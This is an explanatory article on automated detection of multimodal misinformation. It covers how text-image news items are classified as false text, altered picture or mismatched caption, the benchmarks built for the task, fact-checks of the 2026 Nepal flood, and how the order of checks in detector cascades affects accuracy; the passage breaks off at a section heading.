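# Detecting false news items by separating textual distortion, visual distortion and image-caption mismatch

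## What can be false in a news item with a photograph?

Multimodal misinformation detection is automated fact-checking of words and pictures together. It usually examines a short news text or a social media post with one photograph. People have doctored photographs for as long as photography has existed, and writing a false caption takes no skill. Software that checks both the text and the picture to determine whether an item is misleading is much newer. Software that also identifies which part is at fault is newer still, and the first benchmark for that task dates from 2024.

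In an invented example, a local news site publishes this report: "The river Senn flooded the town of Halvik on Tuesday night. Four hundred people left their homes. Nobody died." Below it is a photograph of brown water in a main street, with an old stone bridge in the background. The item can reach a reader in four versions.

- **True.** Everything happened as the text says, and a resident took the photograph in Halvik on Wednesday morning.
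- **False text.** The photograph is the same, but the text now says that the flood killed ninety people.
- **Altered picture.** The text is the true one. Somebody has edited the photograph so that the stone bridge lies broken in the water, while the real bridge still stands.
- **Real picture of another flood.** The text is again the true one, and nobody has touched the photograph. But the photographer took it three years earlier, in a different town.

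All four look equally plausible on a phone screen.

### The three failure types

The central definitions in this literature come from *MMFakeBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 11,000 text-image pairs. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers.

In *textual distortion*, the text makes a false claim and the picture supports it. The label applies whether or not the picture is genuine, so a news item reporting ninety invented deaths in Halvik is textual distortion even if its photograph came from an image generator.

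In *visual distortion* the text is true, but the picture contains altered or fabricated elements that conflict with fact. Brightening the sky in a photograph of Halvik doesn't count because it contradicts no fact, and Liu and colleagues excluded such merely aesthetic edits when they picked their examples.

In *image-caption mismatch*, the text and the picture are each correct alone, but together they suggest a connection that does not exist. The most common form in the datasets is the *out-of-context image*, a real, unaltered photograph reused with a caption about another event, person, place or time, as in the fourth Halvik version.

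Research papers use longer names for the same things: textual veracity distortion (TVD), visual veracity distortion (VVD) and cross-modal consistency distortion (CCD).

### The types in a real flood

On August 26, 2026, a flash flood devastated the border region between Nepal and Tibet, and within three weeks fact-checkers had documented examples of all three types from the disaster. Several of the examples are videos, but the types apply to them in the same way.

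The textual distortion concerned the High-frequency Active Auroral Research Program (HAARP), a facility in Alaska for studying the upper atmosphere that conspiracy theorists often claim controls the weather. In *Fake flood footage inundates social media after Nepal disaster*, a fact check for the Australian news agency AAP, Nicholas describes a Facebook post that combined a genuine video of the landslide with the false claim that the disaster was "made by HAARP". *HAARP didn’t cause the flood on the Nepal-Tibet border* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, gives the verdict "False" because HAARP cannot control the weather. Atkinson, in *AI content masquerades as Nepal flood disaster coverage*, reports the US Geological Survey's explanation that part of a glacier probably broke off.

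One example of visual distortion is a picture of a house in Nuwakot, Nepal, that had supposedly survived the flood. A Facebook account with more than a million followers posted it. Full Fact reports in *Fake image of Nepal house goes viral* (2026) that a very similar house did survive, but the picture came from an AI image generator. Full Fact ran it through OpenAI's detection tool, which found that OpenAI software had produced it. A digital forensics team at the University at Buffalo independently reached the same conclusion.

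The picture in this example is fabricated, but what it depicts is close to the truth, so whether it "conflicts with fact" depends on which fact is meant. *FAKE Before And After Images Of Nepal Flood Damage* (Thompson, 2026) examines a clearer case, a pair of before-and-after pictures of a Nepalese town. Both pictures carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google developed and that OpenAI's tools now also embed.

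In one mismatch, a Facebook post falsely presented a landslide clip as footage from Nepal, and the clip had collected more than 360,000 views. Nicholas ran a reverse image search, which uses a picture instead of words to look for earlier copies online. He found that an Australian news site had published the clip on July 3, 2021, after a landslide in Atami, Japan. The Facebook poster had reversed the clip but made no other changes to it.

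Photographs spread the same way, sometimes through newsrooms. Munmun, writing for the fact-checking site Dismislab, traced one flood picture to Reuters, which published it on March 11, 2024 with a report on floods in West Sumatra. Outlets as far away as Kyrgyzstan and Uganda later ran it with stories about other floods without marking it as a file photo. The Indian fact-checker Factly found a 2017 photograph of floods in Bihar being shared as a picture of recent floods in Punjab and Haryana.

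Real posts do not always fit one type. Nicholas also found a Spanish-language post on X which announced that thousands had died in Nepal, when officials had confirmed 160 deaths and believed 558 people were missing. The clip showed a 2025 mudslide in India. The post's text is doubtful and its clip shows the wrong event, so a system that must choose one label will miss one of the two problems.

### Why the type matters

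Each fault needs its own check. To find out whether ninety people died in Halvik, one looks for a casualty count from the authorities and can ignore the photograph. To find out whether someone edited the photograph to make the bridge look broken, one looks for an unedited original or for traces in the file, such as watermarks or irregular noise and compression. To find out whether the photograph shows Halvik, one needs to know who first published it, when, and with what caption.

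A check that detects one fault can be useless on another. *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a survey by Google researchers and several fact-checking organisations, gives two examples. Forensic analysis of pixels finds nothing in an unaltered photograph, and out-of-context images are normally unaltered. A search for the original of a fully AI-generated picture also finds nothing, because there is no original. In either case, a clean result proves very little unless the checker already knows which fault to suspect.

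Detectors that examine only the text or only the picture cannot reliably detect a mismatch between the two, however well they are trained, because the information that separates the cases is not in their input. *The Paradigm Shift* (Ai, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of fake-news detection with modern AI models, makes this argument formally, and the Halvik item illustrates it. The true version and the version with the wrong photograph have identical text, so a text-only detector must give both the same answer, and one of those answers is wrong. The borrowed photograph also appeared three years earlier with an accurate report of the flood it shows, so a picture-only detector must give that report the same answer as the misleading one.

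The corrections differ too. For the ninety deaths, the editor corrects the number and can keep the photograph. For the broken bridge, the editor keeps the report and removes the picture. The out-of-context photograph only needs its true place and date restored. Labeling an item just "fake" can do some harm, since readers may think the label covers the whole item. In its verdict on the Nepalese house, Full Fact acknowledges that a similar house survived before calling the picture a fake, but a detector that outputs only "fake" cannot include that information.

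### How fact-checkers sort pictures

Fact-checkers had their own categories before researchers settled on these three. The best-known scheme is MediaReview, a set of machine-readable tags that search engines and social networks can use to identify a fact-checker's conclusion about an image or video. The Reporters' Lab at Duke University developed it from a *Washington Post* guide to manipulated video. Nieman Lab (2020) reported that an early draft allowed six ratings: Authentic, MissingContext, Cropped, Transformed, Edited and ImageMacro (roughly, a meme with text on it). Duke Reporters' Lab's *MediaReview* (2022), a review of the first 1,156 entries, defines Missing Context as "presenting unaltered media in an inaccurate manner", which is nearly the same as the out-of-context image.

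These ratings describe only the picture, while an older companion scheme, ClaimReview, covers the truth of the words. A genuine video of a politician therefore gets the rating "Original" whether the politician is lying or telling the truth.

Dufour and colleagues use three categories, which may overlap. *Content manipulations* change or synthesise the pixels. *Context manipulations* give false details about what a picture shows or when and where it was taken. *Text-based images* are false written claims in image files. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) draws a newer dataset from Community Notes, the system on X that lets users attach corrections to posts, and classifies visual misinformation as miscaptioned, edited or AI-generated.

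| Scheme | False claim, genuine picture | Altered or generated picture | Genuine picture, wrong setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Textual distortion | Visual distortion | Image-caption mismatch |
| MediaReview | Original (the false claim goes into ClaimReview) | Edited, Transformed | Missing Context |
| Dufour and colleagues | Text-based image, if the claim is written in the picture | Content manipulation | Context manipulation |
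| Chrysidis and colleagues | No category | Edited, AI-generated | Miscaptioned |

The columns line up less well than the table suggests. Atkinson describes a video of a jet bombing a dam, captioned with the claim that sabotage caused the Nepal flood. The clip had been online since May 2026, months before the flood. This is a context manipulation in the scheme of Dufour and colleagues, because the caption misstates what the footage shows, but it is textual distortion under the definitions of Liu and colleagues, because the claim about sabotage is false whatever the footage shows. Mismatch in the strict sense requires a text that is true by itself. Fact-checkers have no reason to apply that condition, so their counts of wrong-context pictures must include some items that a researcher would file under false text.

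None of these columns covers deception that uses technically accurate material arranged to steer the reader. For example, a true report on Halvik whose only photograph shows the town's one looted shop counts as real in the three-type scheme. Ai and colleagues instead score an item on three scales: whether the media is authentic, whether text and picture agree, and whether the presentation is manipulative. The last scale is meant for this kind of deception. They add the weighted scores to the result of checking the claim against outside sources.

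### How common each type is

Wrong context is the most common fault in every large count of misleading pictures. The Duke figures from 2022 cover entries by 43 outlets in 22 countries, and 56% of the items were rated Missing Context. Another 20% were rated Original, and according to the fact-checkers many of those were unaltered videos of people making false claims. The remaining 24% had other ratings. When the Duke lab started the project in 2019, it expected sophisticated fakes to be the main threat.

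AMMeBa is much larger. Dufour and colleagues had 83 trained raters work through 135,838 English-language fact checks, treating each one as true and adding no judgment. About 80% of the recent false claims depended on an image, video or audio. Among misleading images, context manipulations were the most common type at every point with enough data, followed by text-based images and then content manipulations. The types that take less effort were more common, and a false caption requires no editing. In most context manipulations, the false caption was written on the image itself, so anyone who shared the picture also shared the claim. This matters for detectors that expect the caption as separate text.

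AI-generated images were scarce in AMMeBa until the spring of 2023 and then rose fast, but the data stop in November 2023. Chrysidis and colleagues cover the period up to January 2026. Of about 66,000 image posts on X that had received a corrective note, 60.2% were miscaptioned, 23.3% edited and 16.3% AI-generated. For about 86,000 video posts, the figures were 75.6%, 9.3% and 12.8%. The AI-generated share rose throughout, with jumps that often coincided with the release of new image and video generators. The share of AI-generated images among the most popular 1% of posts was 1.56 times their share of all the image posts. For miscaptioned images, the ratio was 0.91.

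Keyword rules and a vision-language model assigned these labels. When the researchers checked a sample of 600 by hand, they agreed with the automatic label for 91% to 95% of the images, depending on the category, so labelling noise is unlikely to change the ranking. A bigger worry is that the scheme covers only miscaptioned, edited and AI-generated images, with no category for a false claim posted with a genuine, relevant photograph. Some of these posts were probably labelled "miscaptioned", so the 60% is best read as an upper limit for mismatch in the strict sense.

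Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for AI in Britain. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, they report that confirmed or suspected AI content accounted for 24% of all Full Fact's checks between January 2025 and March 2026, up from 8% a year earlier. The figure covers audio and video as well as images, and it is imprecise because Full Fact confirmed AI involvement without reservation in only 33 of the 112 articles.

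All these samples are biased by how claims are selected. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues point out that fact-checkers pick claims that seem worth checking and tend to drop investigations that come to nothing. The volunteers who write Community Notes also choose which posts to address. So the ranking of the visual faults is fairly reliable, but the exact percentages describe only what people chose to correct. No survey here measures how often a false text appears with a photograph that has nothing wrong with it, a figure needed to compare all three types.

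### Detectors and their scores

Most detectors before 2024 assumed one known type of falsehood, although real posts don't come labelled by type. Some judged only whether a text was false, others only whether a picture was fake or whether picture and caption agreed, and researchers tested each mostly on its own type. Liu and colleagues introduced the name *mixed-source detection* for the more realistic task, in which a system must classify each item as real, textual distortion, visual distortion or mismatch without being told which to expect. When they tested six existing detectors and 15 vision-language models on such a mixture, the detectors generalised poorly. The vision-language models did better but still left a lot of room for improvement.

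A *vision-language model* works like a text chatbot but accepts pictures as well as words. One component converts the picture into numbers that the language component processes with the text, and the model then writes an answer. Given the Halvik report and its photograph, it can describe the street, comment on the claim and name a failure type, using what it learned in training. It has no access to yesterday's casualty figures unless someone provides them.

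An *agent* is the same kind of model run in a loop. The model writes a next step, such as a search for deaths in the Halvik flood. A program runs the search and returns the results, and the model continues from there. The agent might also use a reverse image search or a forensic program. The order in which it should make its checks is a separate design question.

Researchers often test such systems *zero-shot*, meaning the system gets a description of the task but no training on examples of it. A system trained on thousands of items from a dataset may have learned patterns specific to that dataset, so zero-shot results are usually a better guide to how a model will handle unfamiliar material. Even so, some of the test items may have been in the model's original training data.

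Two scores recur in the results. *Accuracy* is the share of items that the system labels correctly. It is easy to understand, and it can hide a complete failure on a rare type. *Macro-F1* is harder to fool. For each type one takes the *precision* (of the items the system gave this label, the share that deserved it) and the *recall* (of the items that deserved the label, the share that got it). F1 combines the two:

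F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the types, so a rare type weighs as much as a common one.

A set of 100 flood reports in the proportions of MMFakeBench would contain 30 real reports, 30 with false text, 10 with an altered picture and 30 with a picture that doesn't match the caption. A system could label all ten reports with altered pictures as real and classify the other 90 correctly.

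| Type | Items | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 30 | 30/40 = 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Textual distortion | 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Visual distortion | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Image-caption mismatch | 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The system's accuracy is 90% even though it cannot recognise a doctored photograph. Its macro-F1 is (0.86 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 4, or about 71%. The ten errors lower macro-F1 twice, by making the score for visual distortion zero and by reducing precision for real items. A system that labels every item real has an accuracy of 30% and a macro-F1 of about 12%. A score of 50% is therefore much better on this four-way test than on an evenly split test of real against fake, where a coin toss would achieve it.

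## How are test items made and labelled?

Liu and colleagues built MMFakeBench by taking texts and pictures from older datasets, producing more with generative models, and combining texts with pictures according to a set of recipes. Each recipe produces one kind of fault, so the researchers could label an item by how they made it, without asking experts what was wrong with it.

Of the 11,000 pairs, 3,300 have false text, 1,100 have a false picture, 3,300 are mismatches and 3,300 are real. The researchers set aside 1,000 pairs as a validation set for tuning systems and kept 10,000 for the test. The texts are captions and headlines, averaging 15.8 words for real ones and 12.6 for fake ones. The falsehoods fall into 12 sub-types, of which five are kinds of false text, two are kinds of false picture and five are kinds of mismatch. The false-text sub-types depend on the origin of both the rumour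 and its picture.

### False text

The rumours come from three sources. Some circulated in the real world and had already been checked by fact-checking websites, PolitiFact for politics and GossipCop for celebrity news. Others come from FEVER, a dataset whose makers altered Wikipedia sentences by hand to make them false. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote the rest. It invented false headlines about gossip, science, health or politics, falsified true claims, and rewrote existing falsehoods in a more serious and convincing style, because the altered Wikipedia sentences are short and sound artificial.

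Each rumour then needed a supporting picture. For sensitive subjects such as politics, Liu and colleagues avoided creating risky new images and instead used real photographs from VisualNews, a collection of captioned pictures from the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post. For each rumour, they chose the photograph with the highest score from CLIP, a model that rates how similar in meaning a picture and a text, or two texts, are.

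Stable Diffusion XL, DALL-E 3 or Midjourney V6, chosen at random, generated a picture for each of the altered Wikipedia sentences, the rumours ChatGPT based on them and some harmless gossip. A bare rumour makes a poor prompt for an image generator, so ChatGPT first turned it into a description of a scene. One worked example in ChatGPT's instructions turns the rumour that the guitarist Carlos Santana is a US president into a description of him standing in the White House at a podium with the presidential seal, with an American flag behind him and cameras flashing.

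### False pictures

Half of the false pictures are Photoshop edits from Fakeddit, a dataset of Reddit posts. They come from a forum where people compete to alter photographs. Fakeddit has 7,693 such images, but many are harmless retouching or decoration, so ten volunteers selected 550 that contradict a fact.

The other half are AI-generated. Liu and colleagues took true captions from VisualNews and from MS-COCO, a large set of captioned everyday photographs. They told ChatGPT to write like a science fiction author and add something contrary to objective fact. For example, a caption about scenic boats on the Thames became a scene in which the Queen's face appears in the river. After a manual check, Midjourney V6 generated a picture from the caption and the addition. The item pairs that picture with the original, true caption.

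Other examples in ChatGPT's instructions include angels greeting people on a snowy mountain and a man holding a huge fireball. Readers can see that such pictures are false without knowing anything about the event. The edited photograph of the Halvik bridge is harder to detect, because bridges do collapse and only someone who knows that this one still stands can tell that the picture is false. The class therefore contains many obviously absurd pictures, and a system's score on it is weak evidence of how well it detects plausible fakes.

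### Mismatches

Three of the five sub-types of mismatch come from NewsCLIPpings, a dataset that pairs real news captions with real photographs from other stories. Depending on the sub-type, the wrong photograph is plausible because it shows similar subject matter, the person named in the caption, or a similar setting.

In the remaining two, either the words or the picture has been edited. Some of the edited captions come from the DGM4 dataset, in which software had replaced words carrying sentiment with words of the opposite sentiment. In one published example, the caption describes the Liverpool footballer Alberto Moreno crying after he scores a goal. The other edited items come from COCO-Counterfactuals, which contains ordinary captioned photographs and a second version of each, with some detail changed in both the caption and the photograph. An image-editing model made the second photograph.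 Liu and colleagues paired the changed caption with the original photograph and the original caption with the changed photograph, and used CLIP to keep the cases with a clear difference in meaning.

The edited items are hard to distinguish from items in the other classes. If Moreno was celebrating, a caption that says he is crying is false, so the item could equally be labelled textual distortion. To avoid this problem, Liu and colleagues removed the DGM4 captions that became factually wrong after the edit, but the Moreno example suggests that some remain. Edited pictures also occur in two classes. A Photoshopped picture counts as visual distortion if it contradicts a fact, while a picture with one altered object counts as a mismatch if the scene is possible and only disagrees with its caption. A forensic program that detects the editing therefore cannot choose between those two labels.

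The 3,300 real pairs come in equal numbers from six sources: MS-COCO, Fakeddit and the four news outlets in VisualNews. These sources also supplied material for the fakes, so a system cannot learn that BBC photographs are always genuine. The six sources include no real counterpart to the rumour collections.

### One label for each item

The recipes add up to a rule that one can apply to any item, in this order:

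1. If the text is false, the item is textual distortion, whatever the picture.
2. If the text is true and the picture contradicts a fact, the item is visual distortion.
3. If neither is wrong alone but they do not belong together, the item is a mismatch.
4. Otherwise the item is real.

The false report of ninety deaths in Halvik is therefore still labelled textual distortion even if its picture is the edited photograph of the broken bridge or a photograph of a flood in another town, and the label does not record the fault in the picture. Since a false text is enough to determine the label, the rule also favours systems that check the text first.

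This affects many items, because every rumour in MMFakeBench has either a generated picture or a photograph from another news story. A system that answers "visual distortion" for a rumour with a fabricated picture, or "mismatch" for a political rumour with a photograph from another story, has found a real fault but is marked wrong. One label per item keeps the scoring simple, but a fact-checker would want to report both faults, as Nicholas did with the Spanish-language post that combined a doubtful death toll with a clip from the wrong country.

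### How people did on the same items

Liu and colleagues also gave the task to 80 people. Each received 50 random items from the validation set and had to say where the misinformation came from, if there was any. They chose the right one of four classes for 37.9% of the items.

That is a low score, since always answering "mismatch" would be expected to get 30%. The participants did better on macro-F1, scoring 35.9% against about 12% for the constant answer, so they did pick up some real differences between the classes. On the simpler question of real or fake, they got 56.8% right, while always answering "fake" would have scored 70% because 70% of the items are fake. The participants probably did not expect so many fakes.

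In about 43 of every 100 answers, the participant misjudged whether the item was fake. In another 19, the participant correctly identified a fake but named the wrong fault, though some of those answers may have been defensible because of the one-label rule.

Liu and colleagues take the high error rate as a sign that the dataset is confusing and realistic. But their paper mentions neither a time limit nor any chance to search for information, so the test most likely measured what people can tell from the screen alone. That is the wrong thing to measure for many of these items, because nobody can tell from a headline and a stock photograph whether a politician signed a particular bill. A fact-checker would look it up. It is unknown how people would score with a browser and ten minutes per item. Machines can score above 37.9%, since GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model of 2023, reached 54.0%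 on the validation set with a plain prompt.

### Asking one question at a time

*MFC-Bench* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) divides similar material into three tasks. Each of its 35,000 items comes with one yes/no question. For 31,000 items, the question is whether someone has manipulated the item. For another 2,000 it is whether the claim matches the image, and for the last 2,000 it is whether the claim is true "based on the image".

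The manipulation task covers seven techniques. Five change the picture by swapping a face, changing a facial expression, replacing the background, regenerating the whole picture with Stable Diffusion, or editing it in Photoshop. The other two change the text. The first replaces the place or time. In one altered caption, Justin Trudeau greets people at the Tower of London instead of in Saint John, New Brunswick. The second uses GPT-4 to reverse the tone, for example by turning a neutral sentence about a man who needs a licence and a disaster plan for his rabbit into a complaint about excessive rules.

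"Manipulated" is a broader category than textual or visual distortion. The largest group of fakes is the 5,000 regenerated pictures, which a generator makes from the original photograph and caption to preserve their content. A photograph of a man giving a speech becomes a synthetic picture of somebody giving a speech. Wang and colleagues count that picture as manipulated because of how it was made. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, one would first have to ask which fact it contradicts, and the generated picture of the house in Nuwakot raises the same difficulty.

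Wang and colleagues label a claim "Refuted" when the picture does not support it. In their example, a claim about how elephants see humans appears next to a picture of plants, which gives no evidence for or against the claim. A model that answers "no" to the question about truth has therefore judged how the claim relates to its picture without checking whether the claim is true.

People did much better here than on MMFakeBench, with 76.8% accuracy overall. They scored 75.7% on manipulation, 74.0% on matching and 96.0% on truth given the image. The items and participants differ, so the gap has no single clear cause. Still, knowing which fault to look for must help, and people don't get that information in mixed-source detection.

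### Labelling two faults at once

DGM4, the source of the Moreno caption, takes the opposite approach to the one-label rule. Shao, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and Grounding Multi-Modal Media Manipulation and Beyond*, started from VisualNews items that show people and made four kinds of edit:

- **Face swap.** Software replaces the largest face in the photograph with a celebrity's.
- **Face attribute.** Software changes the expression, for example from a smile to anger, and leaves the identity alone.
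- **Text swap.** A caption about the same person at a different event replaces the original one.
- **Text attribute.** A language model reverses the sentiment of the caption, so that "greeted" can become "detained".

Each item's label has four yes/no entries, one for each type of edit. An item with a swapped face and a reversed caption gets "yes" twice. Of the 230,000 pairs, 77,426 are untouched and 152,574 are manipulated. Of the manipulated pairs, 32,693 (about 21%) have edits in both the picture and the text. Shao and colleagues also drew a box around each altered face and marked each altered word, so a system can be scored on whether it locates the edits.

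DGM4's labels describe editing operations, which correspond poorly to the three failure types. A text swap, for example, creates an image-caption mismatch even though it changes the text, because the new caption is a genuine news caption, presumably true, from another photograph of the same person. No one checks claims against the facts in the DGM4 process, so a system can do well on it without any information about the news.

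The edits also tend to make the picture and text disagree, which helps a detector. Two later datasets remove this clue. In *Beyond Artificial Misalignment* (2025), the caption's name is changed to match a swapped face, and its emotional words are changed to match an altered expression. The dataset has more than 260,000 items. *The Coherence Trap* (2025) uses a vision-language model to write new text that fits the altered face. In such items, the picture and text are both false but support each other. MMFakeBench's rumours with generated pictures are similar, but their label covers only the text.

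### Leaving the easy cases out

*VERITE* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,000 image-caption pairs built from claims that people had really spread. The claims came from 260 articles on the fact-checking site Snopes and 78 from Reuters, all about pictures with misleading captions. Each article supplied a picture, the false claim about it and the true account.

One article concerned a photograph of a collapsed railway bridge that was supposedly from the war in Ukraine in 2022. The bridge had collapsed near Murmansk, Russia, in June 2020. The photograph is labelled "true" when paired with the correct description and "miscaptioned" when paired with the war claim. For the "out-of-context" class, the researchers searched Google for a similar picture, found one of a collapsed bridge in Chile, and paired it with the correct description of the Russian bridge. The three classes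 have 338, 338 and 324 pairs.

This scheme covers only part of what MMFakeBench covers, but divides that part more finely. Papadopoulos and colleagues separate a false caption on a genuine picture from a true caption on the wrong picture. They exclude pictures altered to deceive, and false claims whose picture is only decorative, such as a claim that dead people had turned up to vote, shown with a loosely related photograph. They exclude these items because a detector can judge them from the text or the picture alone, which defeats the purpose of testing the two together. However, rumours with a supporting picture make up 30% of MMFakeBench, and many real posts look like that, so a high score on one set does not predict a high score on the other.

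| Item | Liu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Shao and colleagues | Papadopoulos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False text, genuine picture | Textual distortion | Manipulated or Refuted, depending on the task | Text attribute, if the edit reversed the sentiment | Miscaptioned if the claim is about the picture, otherwise excluded |
| True text, altered picture | Visual distortion, if it contradicts a fact | Manipulated | Face swap or face attribute | Excluded |
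| True text, genuine picture of something else | Mismatch | Not matched | Text swap | Out of context |
| False text, altered picture | Textual distortion | Not included | Two labels | Excluded |

### Where the other datasets fall

In January 2026, Ai and colleagues classified datasets from the wider field by the three failure types. The text of their survey gives the number of datasets as 32, but the table lists 35. Twenty cover only false text, including most of the early rumour collections from Twitter and Weibo. Four combine false text with mismatches, three have only mismatches, and one (Fakeddit) has only false pictures. Seven cover all three types to some degree, and MMFakeBench is one of four with an entry in every column of the table.

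The tally is rough. Ai and colleagues list VERITE as a text-only dataset, although every misleading item in it depends on how a caption relates to a picture. They also describe MM-COVID, a collection of pandemic news, as covering all three types in their main text, but list it under only false text in their table. The broad trend from collections of rumours to datasets that mix several faults does not depend on such details.

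MFND, one of the newer datasets in the survey, appeared in May 2025 with 125,000 items. It sorts them by whether the text is real or fake and whether the picture is real or fake, which gives four classes, including one for items in which both are fake. A rumour with a generated picture would go in that class instead of being labelled only as a fault of the text. But the four classes don't identify a mismatch between real text and a real picture, such as a true report on the Halvik flood with a photograph of another flood.

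## In what order are the checks made?

The best-known system for mixed-source detection checks the text first, then the picture, then whether the two belong together, and it stops as soon as one check reports a fault. A fixed sequence of this kind is a *decision cascade*. The system is MMD-Agent, which Liu and colleagues published together with MMFakeBench. It consists of a series of prompts for one vision-language model, plus a Wikipedia search, and it handles an item in up to three stages:

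1. The model names the key entity in the caption, such as a person or a town, and a program looks it up on Wikipedia. The model then considers whether any objective fact supports or refutes the caption. If it concludes that the facts refute the caption, the label is textual distortion and the process ends.
2. Otherwise the model describes anything in the picture that goes against objective fact. If it finds something, the label is visual distortion and the process ends.
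3. Otherwise the model describes what the picture shows and compares this with the caption. If they disagree, the label is mismatch. If they agree, the label is real.

Liu and colleagues give an example of an item that fails at each stage. A caption denying that the basketball player Magic Johnson ever played for the Lakers fails in the first, because the Wikipedia search shows that he spent his whole NBA career with them. The caption about boats on the Thames passes the first stage, but the item fails in the second because the Queen's face is in the water. A caption about Barack Obama walking near a white building fails in the third, because the model detects a man walking towards a white car in the picture.

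### The stopping rule

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Mixed-Source Multi-Modal Misinformation Detection with Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, wrote this procedure down as a formula for their own system, AgentM3D, which makes the same three checks. Let δ be 1 if a check reports a distortion and 0 if it doesn't. Let α be 1 if a check runs and 0 if the system skips it. Then:

α(text) = 1

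α(picture) = 1 − δ(text)

α(pairing) = (1 − δ(text)) × (1 − δ(picture))

The text check always runs. The picture check runs only if the text passes, and the pairing check runs only if the picture also passes. A system labels an item "real" only if it passes all three.

If every check gives the right answer, the four versions of the Halvik flood report go through the cascade as follows.

| Version | Text check | Picture check | Pairing check | Label |
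|---|---|---|---|---|
| True report | Passes | Passes | Passes | Real |
| Ninety invented deaths | Alarm | Skipped | Skipped | Textual distortion |
| Edited picture of a broken bridge | Passes | Alarm | Skipped | Visual distortion |
| Photograph of another town's flood | Passes | Passes | Alarm | Mismatch |

Checks also make mistakes, and a missed fault has different consequences from a false alarm. Suppose the search finds nothing about Halvik and the text check passes the report of ninety deaths. The later checks could still flag the item, but the photograph is genuine and does show the Halvik flood, so the item is probably classified as real. If the text check wrongly rejects the true report, the cascade stops and no later check can correct the error. A genuine report must therefore pass all three checks without a false alarm, and each added check makes that a little less likely.

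Stopping early also hides faults, because the picture check never runs on a report whose text has failed. An editor relying on the result could correct the figure of ninety deaths and leave a doctored photograph in place.

### Why the text comes first

Jiang and colleagues start with the text because it usually contains the main claim and takes little computation to check. The cascade can therefore filter out many false items before checking their pictures.

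It is hard to dispute that the main claim of a news item is usually in its text. Readers learn very little from a photograph of brown water in a street until somebody writes a place, a date and a death toll under it.

The resources a text check needs depend on how thorough it is. Jiang and colleagues use a Wikipedia lookup, which needs few. *MERIT* (Shopnil, Duwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes nine questions about the headline in three rounds, runs a web search for each, reads up to five results per question and writes an answer with citations. Its picture check is a single prompt. In a system like that, the text check almost certainly uses the most resources, and MERIT runs it after the other two.

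The strongest reason to check the text first is the labelling rule of MMFakeBench, which gives a false text priority over any fault in the picture. A cascade that starts with the text will report the text fault whenever it finds one, which matches the benchmark's label.

The pairing check comes last because Liu and colleagues' definition of a mismatch requires the text and the picture to each be acceptable alone. Comparing the two can show that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. For example, the check would flag both a genuine photograph of the intact Halvik bridge with a caption saying the bridge collapsed and an edited photograph of a broken bridge with a caption saying it held. The first should be labelled textual distortion and the second visual distortion. Disagreement is good evidence of a mismatch only when the text and the picture have each passed their own check.

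### What the order can change

Suppose that each check gives the same answer for an item no matter when it runs or what the other checks reported. Then the order has no effect on whether the cascade calls an item real or false. The cascade calls an item real only if all three checks pass it:

real = (1 − δ(text)) × (1 − δ(picture)) × (1 − δ(pairing))

This product is the same in any order. If at least one check would raise an alarm, the cascade either reaches that check or stops earlier at another alarm, and the verdict is "false" in both cases. The checks don't have to be statistically independent. They may fail on the same difficult items, as long as no check's answer is affected by another's.

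The order does affect which type of fault the system names and how much computation it uses. An example with invented rates shows by how much. (Here the errors do have to be statistically independent, because the calculation multiplies the rates.)

- The text check catches 70% of false texts and passes 90% of sound ones.
- The picture check catches 80% of false pictures and passes 90% of sound ones.
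- The pairing check catches 75% of mismatches and passes 85% of well-matched pairs.

The test set has 1,000 items in the proportions of MMFakeBench: 300 real, 300 with false text, 100 with a false picture and 300 mismatched. Half of the false texts come with a generated picture, which the picture check treats as false. Otherwise, each item has only the fault it is labelled with.

When the system checks the text first, it labels a real item correctly if the item passes all three checks, which happens for 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85, or about 69%, of real items. It labels 70% of false texts correctly. A false picture has to pass the text check before the picture check can catch it, so the system labels 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of false pictures correctly. A mismatch has to pass both of those checks first, so the system labels 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.75, or about 61%, of mismatches correctly.

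If the picture is checked first, a news item with a false text and a generated picture gets the right label only if the picture check misses the picture and the text check then catches the text. That happens for 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% of such items.

| Items | Number | Right label, text first | Right label, picture first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 300 | 207 | 207 |
| False text, genuine picture | 150 | 105 | 95 |
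| False text, generated picture | 150 | 105 | 21 |
| False picture | 100 | 72 | 80 |
| Mismatch | 300 | 182 | 182 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | 1,000 | 671 | 584 |

Both orders correctly classify about 788 of the 1,000 items as real or false. The difference of 87 comes entirely from the type of false news assigned.

Nearly all of the difference between the two orders comes from false texts with generated pictures. If no false text had such a picture, checking the picture first would get about 658 items right, only 13 fewer than checking the text first. The overlap in the example is realistic, since about 58% of the false texts in MMFakeBench come with an AI-generated picture. Better checks would not solve the problem. If all three were perfect, checking the text first would get all 1,000 items right, but checking the picture first would get only 850, because the picture check would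 flag all 150 false texts with generated pictures before their text was checked.

This advantage comes partly from the benchmark's convention of ranking text faults above picture faults. If the ranking were reversed, checking the picture first would do better on those items.

A system could also run all three checks in any order, or at the same time, and rank the results afterwards, naming the text fault if there is one, otherwise the picture fault, otherwise the mismatch. In the example this would also get 671 items right, and the system could list the other faults for an editor. The cascade needs less computation, because it stops at the first alarm and so makes about 2,270 checks for 1,000 items instead of 3,000.

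Starting with the text check or the picture check saves about the same number of checks. Starting with the text takes 1,000 text checks and 720 picture checks, while starting with the picture takes 1,000 picture checks and 725 text checks. Both orders need about 554 pairing checks. If saving resources is the only concern, the check that uses fewer should go first, and for a system with a thorough web search that could be the picture check.

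### When one check influences the next

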